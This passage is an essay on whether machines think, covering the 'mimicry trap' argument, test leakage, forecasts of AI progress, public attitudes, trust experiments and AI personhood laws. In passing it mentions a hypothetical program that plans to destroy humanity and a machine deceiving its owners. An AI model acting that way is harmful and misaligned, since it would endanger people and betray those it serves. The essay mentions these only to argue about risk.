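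Knowing how a machine was built also affects how likely people think it is to be intelligent before they examine it. Gilestro asks readers to imagine that a present-day language model had arrived in a probe from another planet, with the same behaviour and internal workings but no record of how it was made. He thinks many people would consider it more likely to be intelligent than the model they know. He grants that a system's history is evidence about it, but asks how much weight that history should still carry once people have studied the system itself.

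The calculation for three passes works only if the tests are independent, and they may not be if the passes share a cause. If the answers to all three tests were on the same leaked web page, a machine that passed the first by copying would pass the others too. The second and third passes would add no evidence, so the probability should stay at 0.17.

Usually, people don't know whether the answers have leaked. Suppose that a thinker passes each test 80 per cent of the time and a non-thinker 20 per cent, but that there is a one in ten chance that all the answers leaked and anything would pass. Three passes then raise the probability that the machine thinks from 0.05 to only about 0.22, compared with 0.77 if a leak were impossible. Ten straight passes would leave it at about 0.09, because without a leak even a thinker would probably have failed one or two, so a perfect record suggests a leak.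 A few problems that nobody has solved before can therefore be better evidence than many high scores on published tests.

### Gilestro's mimicry trap

Dismissing a performance as imitation can be reasonable. Gilestro calls it a "mimicry trap" only when no evidence could change the sceptic's mind, and he offers seven questions for detecting such cases.

| Question for the sceptic | Warning sign | How much it shows |
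|---|---|---|
| What evidence would change your mind? | No test could ever show intelligence | One failure is enough |
| Are you saying that something unobservable is missing? | The outputs match, but the "essence" is absent | One failure is enough |
| Does your conclusion follow from what the thing is? | The verdict is the same whatever it does | One failure is enough |
| Would you apply this standard to people? | Machines face a different standard | Only a pattern counts |
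| Did the criteria change after something met them? | A test loses its value once a machine passes | Only a pattern counts |
| Are you objecting to how it works, not to what it does? | The mechanism cancels the performance | Only a pattern counts |
| Do you treat learning as a disqualification? | Training data count against machines, but education doesn't count against people | Only a pattern counts |

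He also asks sceptics what would make them concede, and sets three conditions for the answer. The criterion must be operational, meaning that someone could run the test and measure the result. It must be consistent, meaning that meeting it would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. And the sceptic must fix it in advance and promise to accept the outcome.

Gilestro's main example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as "agency without intelligence". As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, Floridi holds that intelligence requires processing meanings, and that language models process only the form of a text. On this view, nothing a model does could count as evidence that it is intelligent. Gilestro asks for separate, testable grounds for saying that models don't process meanings.

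Floridi's defenders could reply that Gilestro also settles the question by definition. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. This is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. A machine that behaves well enough is then intelligent, whatever else it may lack. Gilestro says that functionalism is what remains when we remove from a definition everything that no observation could falsify. Someone who believes that thinking involves experience will say that this removes the most important part.

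Gilestro has a partial answer. He doesn't claim that functionalism is the right theory of the mind in general, and he leaves open whether machines are conscious. He asks critics only to say what else they require, why it belongs to intelligence and not to consciousness or something else, and what evidence would bear on it. The request is reasonable for intelligence, which people usually judge by results. It is less effective against someone who says that a model is very intelligent but doesn't think, because it has no experiences. That person already counts the missing property as part of consciousness and doesn't disagree with Gilestro about intelligence.

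Gilestro is also too quick to treat a claim that no evidence could overturn as a bad one. No observation could persuade a mathematician that a triangle has four sides, and this is not a flaw in geometry. Searle would fail his first question, at least about performance, but Searle was arguing about what understanding is, and answering him requires finding a mistake in his argument. The question is much more damaging to someone who says the evidence shows that a model is merely imitating, because that person should be able to describe evidence that would have shown the opposite.

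Block's position holds up well. He would change his mind about a machine if he learned that it wasn't looking up its answers, and he applies the same rule to people. Although Block objects to how the machine works, Gilestro allows that a single objection of this kind can be sound.

The demand for consistency is sensible, provided it doesn't mean giving every performance the same weight, because what the performer learned from also matters, as it does with condolences. Gilestro describes a troubling double standard. Loru and colleagues compared how well six language models and non-expert people judged the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time, and the people did no better than chance. In Gilestro's account, the researchers treated the models' success as an illusion of knowledge and the people's failure as the use of different indicators.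 A sceptic could reasonably have asked whether the models had seen the ratings in training. But whatever the answer, it is strange to fault the models for reaching the right ratings by a suspect method while excusing the people's wrong ratings as a difference of method.

The demand to fix criteria in advance can be too strict, because people don't always know what they care about until they meet a new case. The blog post *Summits and Goalposts* (2026) gives an example from a discussion of AI friends. A student who had made friends online, entirely through text, realised that they all assumed they would meet if one of them travelled nearby. Nobody had listed this as a condition of friendship, but it wasn't made up to exclude machines, since the student would already have felt hurt if a friend had come to town without saying so.

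The same post proposes a gentler rule, based on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes. A new criterion is justified if it leads to new tests and predictions, as Chollet's successive versions of ARC have done, and evasive if it only protects the old conclusion. Astronomers made a progressive change when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. They proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe made degenerating changes when they kept adding small circles to the planets' paths to fit what they had already observed. A progressive change can still be wrong, as when astronomers later predicted a planet inside Mercury's orbit that does not exist.

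### A criterion based on process

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, and applies this criterion to both people and machines. A finished proof or painting is only a trace of that activity, and engineers train language models mostly on such traces.

They distinguish three degrees of likeness between a machine and a person. Weak equivalence means producing the same outputs, which is all that a Turing test measures. Hard equivalence means following the same procedure with the same basic machinery, which they consider too much to ask of a computer. Strong equivalence lies between these and means sharing seven features of the process: trying and revising, returning to the work over time, tolerating uncertainty, responding to the material, judging which problems are worthwhile, answering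 to other people, and being changed by the work.

The team rated nine kinds of AI agent on these features. All nine could try and revise, though reasoning models really did so only on hard tasks. Most responded to their material, such as a coding agent that changes its plan because a test fails. None had any of the other five features, although many produced text that suggested they did. For example, every agent received its objective from a person.

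The team also describes audits that both people and machines could take. In one, the problem is worded as if it had a single answer but lacks the information needed to determine one, and the examiner records whether the solver notices. In another, the examiner disputes the answer halfway through to see whether the solver deals with the objection or just gives in. In a third, the solver tries a related problem later, without notes, to show what it has learned.

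This comes close to meeting Gilestro's three demands. It would also exclude Block's machine, which never revises anything. Searle would not be persuaded, because the man in the room could carry out every step of trial and revision without understanding any of it.

But the criterion has its own problems. Richardson and colleagues count the scent trails of ants as an example of returning to work over time, and say that a slime mould has a form of memory in the slime it leaves behind. Yet they don't count the notes an AI agent writes and reads back, because they hold that the solver itself must carry forward what it has learned. It is hard to see why this rule should exclude the notes but not the slime. Some of the features also aren't necessary for thinking in the ordinary sense. A person with severe amnesia might do very badly on returning to a problem weeks later, and somebody who sees the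 point of a joke at once hasn't revised anything, but nobody doubts that both of them think. Because the team treats strong equivalence as a matter of degree, the criterion works better as a description of how far a machine resembles a skilled human worker than as a test of whether it thinks.

### Four sources of the deadlock

Suppose two people disagree about whether the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture was thinking. They may just be using the word differently. If so, when they follow Chalmers's method and stop using the word, they will find that they agree about what the model did, how it did it and whether it felt anything.

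If two people still disagree about whether a model felt anything, no test that either of them knows of will settle it. Someone who is certain that the model had experiences is going beyond what anyone can check, as is someone who is certain that it had none. Progress would require a theory of which physical or computational facts give rise to experience, and philosophers and scientists don't agree on one.

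Two people who disagree about whether a machine thinks may agree on what a thinker could do that an imitation couldn't, but have started with very different priors. This is the only source of disagreement that more testing can remove, as long as the tests don't share a weakness such as leaked answers.

Two people might also disagree because their values differ. Even if both put the probability that a model thinks at 0.77, one might call it a thinker and the other might refuse. One may worry more about mistreating a mind, and the other about trusting a machine with decisions it doesn't understand. Neither is misreading the evidence, since how sure we need to be before acting depends on what happens if we are wrong.

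Turing described a less respectable way for values to influence people's answers, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection. It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He thought this affects most people who consider the question, especially intellectuals, because they value thinking so highly and base their belief in human superiority on it. He offered no refutation and said that consolation would be more appropriate. He added that people who hold this view would probably not be interested in any criteria for machine thought.

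## How these attitudes affect society's response to advanced AI

Turing suspected that people deny that machines can think because they dread the consequences. This denial might lead people to expect too little of machines or to see no danger in them. The linguist Emily Bender thinks that overestimating machines does more harm than underestimating them.

The evidence on whether these attitudes affect society's response to advanced AI is mixed. Forecasters underestimated AI, but nobody has shown that they did so because they denied that it thinks. Americans who say AI could never be conscious far outnumber those who say it could, yet the public still worries about AI. In one study, people were more willing to take a machine's advice if they thought it was intelligent, but not if they thought it was conscious.

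### Forecasts that were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they overestimated progress only slightly.

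Some of the largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

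Todd blames his errors mainly on misreading trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the new pace and the old one. He also misjudged what low scores meant. On the kind of curve these scores follow, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. Someone sure that machines think could have made both mistakes.

Another of his reasons comes closer to the AI effect. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, so he expected machines to lack insight for longer. But he had put a number on his doubt and admitted he was wrong when the results came in, which someone trying to evade the evidence would not have done.

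Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined sales of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that figure by July. Predicting sales doesn't require a view on whether the products think, so this error suggests that people expected change to come more slowly.

If company heads are the most willing to say that AI thinks and the public is the least willing, the order of the groups would fit the claim that denial causes underestimation. But company heads also see models before anyone else does and gain from optimism, which could also explain the order. Todd's comparison can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include a question about whether machines think. A researcher would have to ask each forecaster that question, then compare the errors of those who said yes with the errors of those who said no.

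The link is clearer for a few individuals, whose firm opinions about machine thought seem to have made their forecasts too pessimistic or too optimistic. Steven Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would stop making silly mistakes, because he thought they had no model of the world. Gary Marcus, who also doubts that language models have general intelligence, called a 2025 forecast of AI's progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", but the forecast came true. Herbert Simon, who was confident that machines could think, expected a computer chess champion thirty years before there was one.

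Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks. Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI therefore fits 2026, especially in mathematics, better than 2025.

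### Worry without belief in machine minds

Americans mostly doubt that machines are conscious, but many still worry about AI, which suggests that denying machine thought does not make people complacent. In the February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 40 per cent of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, far more than expected a positive one. Nearly two thirds said AI was advancing too fast, while 2 per cent said too slowly. Sixty-seven per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic about AI than older adults, although they use it more.

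Pew didn't ask the same people whether AI thinks, so the survey can't show whether those who deny it are less worried about AI than those who don't. The survey is good evidence that people aren't complacent about AI in general, but weak evidence of how they see any particular danger. About seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, for example, but someone can worry about that without considering that a machine might deceive its owners.

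US states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws by 1 July 2026, despite federal efforts to stop them, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Many of that year's laws dealt with child safety and consumer protection. This may reflect federal policy as much as public priorities, because President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had listed child safety among the subjects that states could still regulate.

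People can doubt that machines have minds and still worry about them, because the danger from a system depends on what it can do, what its training and instructions steer it towards, and what people let it control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell offers a thought experiment in *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose you study a program and conclude that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan that beats you. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change your prediction.

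This argument works very well for consciousness but less well for understanding. People who say that a machine "doesn't really think" sometimes mean that it will fail on anything unlike its training data. That is a claim about what the machine can do, so whether it is true affects the risk, and if it is wrong they will be unprepared. It is useful to ask them which tasks they expect the machine to fail at.

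A machine can also be dangerous when it fails. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knew how to make computers wise. He was alarmed because he thought computers lacked wisdom, and Bender, who quotes him, is alarmed for much the same reason.

### Bender on the name and Suleyman on the illusion

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term was marketing from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. They wanted a name that would tie together a mixed set of problems, appeal to a funder and distance their work from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. The term now covers programs that predict protein shapes, match photographs of faces, translate and chat. Bender thinks this makes many separate systems look like one flexible machine and lets companies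 use the impression chatbots make on people to sell the others.

She also argues that the name hides the people who do the work. According to a 2020 estimate she cites, about 80 per cent of the effort in making a machine-learning product goes into data, much of it by badly paid workers who label pictures or rate answers. Some supposedly automatic services have also relied on people to operate. Amazon's checkout-free shops, for example, depended on workers in India.

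Bender's other main concern is responsibility. In September 2025 the prime minister of Albania announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that these decisions almost certainly require judgement, so the people elected to exercise it are shirking their duty. She also thinks such arrangements give power to the companies that control the data and computers.

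The origin of a name is poor evidence about the thing it names. Erik the Red is supposed to have given Greenland its misleading name to attract settlers, but the island exists. Bender's claim that these systems are all separate and purpose-built describes current language models poorly, since the same model can translate a letter, write a program and prove a theorem. The hidden labour behind a machine doesn't show that it can't think either, since many people also contribute to a doctor's education.

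Her argument about responsibility is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on what the machine is. Even if Diella made brilliant decisions and understood them all, Albanians would still need a person they could question about the contracts and vote out of office.

Mustafa Suleyman instead fears that people will wrongly believe AI is conscious. Writing as head of Microsoft's AI business, he predicted in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025) that within two or three years developers would be able to build a system that seems conscious but isn't. It would speak fluently, show empathy, remember past conversations, appear to have desires, set its own goals, and talk consistently about what it had felt. He thinks such a system won't arise by accident, so developers can choose not to make one. If they do, he expects many users to campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship.

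Suleyman is inconsistent about whether AI is really conscious. He calls the question a distraction for now, but he relies on his own answer to it when he says that there is no evidence of consciousness in current systems and describes people who believe in it as victims of an illusion. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a 2026 paper, is more careful. It raises the possibility that false beliefs about AI minds lead users to misplace their trust and neglect other people, but it doesn't rule out that some beliefs about AI minds are correct.

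His advice to developers still holds despite this objection. A machine that seems conscious will mislead people if it isn't, and they may mistreat it if it is, so there is a case for not building one yet. The advice also suits a company that sells an AI assistant, since it would be expensive for the company if customers decided that the assistant had rights, but as with IBM's "quick moron" campaign, that motive doesn't make the advice wrong.

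### Who follows a machine's advice

Bender and Suleyman both assume that what people believe about a machine's mind affects how they treat it. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested part of this assumption with 410 US adults. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62 per cent of the time, which was no better than the participants did alone. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time.

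Participants also rated ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100, with averages of 59 for abilities such as reasoning and memory and 12 for feelings such as happiness and fear. Those who rated its intelligence higher took its advice considerably more often, while those who rated its feelings higher took it slightly less often. There was also strong evidence that people who thought ChatGPT more conscious did not take its advice more often. Yet they said they trusted it more in general, so a survey of trust alone would have misrepresented their behavior.

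This study measured beliefs without changing them, so something else about the participants could explain the pattern. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tried to change beliefs by showing people a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental abilities, and the team found the same effect nine months later with new participants.

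In the second experiment, 604 people also answered factual questions with the help of an imaginary assistant called Theta. Those who had seen the companion video agreed with Theta about as often as those who had seen no video (77 and 76 per cent of the time). When Theta's answer contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for participants as a whole. The reminder that Theta was a machine seems to have made them a little more alert to contradictions without making them less willing to accept good answers.

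Bender worked on a related experiment, but the result gives her argument little support. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of imaginary products, one described in human terms and the other in mechanical terms. Overall, people trusted the human-sounding product no more than the other. In the first of the two studies, however, people chose some recommendation programs and personal assistants about 57 per cent of the time when the team described these products as if they could think. The wording may therefore matter for some products, perhaps mainly when it implies intelligence.

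News stories may have even less influence. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, varied whether a story described language models in human or computational terms and found no effect on how much of a mind 529 people attributed to the models.

These results suggest that people who overrate a machine's intelligence are more likely to rely on it too much for facts than people who overrate its feelings. They are weak evidence about Suleyman's fear, because answering forty questions about populations is unlikely to lead anyone to campaign for a program's rights. Colombatto and her co-authors point out that believing a machine has feelings might matter more when the advice is about a relationship or someone's mental health. People who used companion apps more often attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, but they were also less inclined to take its advice about countries.

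### How the law avoids the question

Courts and legislatures have to respond to AI before philosophers agree on what it is, and they mostly do so without deciding whether it thinks. A 2020 US federal law defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar definition. It uses the verb "infers", but only to describe how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. People who disagree about whether a chatbot thinks can still agree that both definitions cover it.

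On 29 September 2026, a US executive order directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than any person, so officials must now use almost the same word for much less capable programs. This may add to the existing confusion about "artificial general intelligence". In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that people who use that term wrongly assume they agree on what it means.

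Courts have refused to recognize machines as inventors or authors without having to decide whether they can invent or think. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system DABUS as the inventor, and a US appeals court ruled against him in 2022. The judges wrote that they didn't need to "ponder these metaphysical matters", because patent law requires an inventor to be an "individual", which means a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023. In 2025 another US appeals court refused Thaler copyright in a picture that he said a machine had made by itself. The court noted that copyright law ties the length of protection to the author's lifetime and provides for the author's heirs, and a machine has neither.

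Some US legislators want to settle the legal status of machines in advance. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, animals or parts of the natural environment. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that Cody Maynard filed a similar bill in Oklahoma. Maynard said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", a comparison that most adults in the 1975 computer survey would have accepted. He was concerned that companies might blame an AI system for a car crash or harm to a child.

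Legal personhood has never depended on having a mind. A corporation is a legal person that can own property and be sued, though nobody thinks it feels pain. A legislature can therefore refuse personhood to AI without taking a position on whether AI thinks.

An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 goes further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities", bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and hold people liable for any harm the systems cause, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants no doubt about the legal status of AI "no matter how sophisticated" it becomes. The declaration is workable as a legal rule, but as a statement about what machines can feel, it is open to Gilestro's objection because no evidence could change it.

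California dealt with the problem of blame without saying whether machines have minds. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that, since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule addresses Maynard's concern and much of Bender's, and it would work equally well if the system turned out to think.

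Other states regulate what a chatbot may lead people to believe. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in the spring of 2026 that requires companion chatbots to tell users every hour that the chatbot is not human, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). New York's governor signed a stricter law in October. Chatbots may not give anyone under 18 reason to believe that they are human, are alive or feel human emotions, and may not present their output as a personal opinion, according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026).

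The New York law matches Suleyman's position on feelings, at least for children, but it doesn't forbid a chatbot to seem intelligent. The ban on personal opinions may be hard to apply, since a chatbot that recommends one book over another could be breaking it. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, said it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

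### Could machine consciousness divide societies?

A survey by Lucius Caviola found Americans split over whether AI could ever be conscious. In Down To Earth, he argues that the issue could become as divisive as abortion or climate change. Some people will form close bonds with AI companions and think it wrong to make them work without pay. Others will find this absurd, or worry about giving rights to powerful systems that might act against human interests. Companies and governments will have money at stake, because protecting AI systems could limit how they train and use them. Experts also disagree, so they can't settle the matter.

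There are reasons to doubt that it will go this far. About a third of Caviola's respondents were unsure, and he says that neither answer is yet tied to a party or ideology. The question also doesn't currently require most people to give anything up. Abortion and climate policy divide people partly because the law forbids things that some of them want to do, whereas nobody has had to stop using a chatbot for the chatbot's sake.

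Opinions about AI can become partisan quickly, though. In 2024 Pew found no meaningful difference between Republicans and Democrats in their confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. By 2026, 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans lacked that confidence. The sponsors of the Ohio and Oklahoma bills are both Republicans. This may be an early sign that AI personhood is becoming partisan too, or it may mean nothing, since two legislators are a tiny sample.

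Caviola adds that agreeing about consciousness wouldn't end the argument, and gives the example of pigs. People generally accept that pigs feel pain but disagree strongly about how to treat them. The example also suggests that people who came to believe an AI system suffers might go on using it, since most people who accept that pigs suffer still eat pork.
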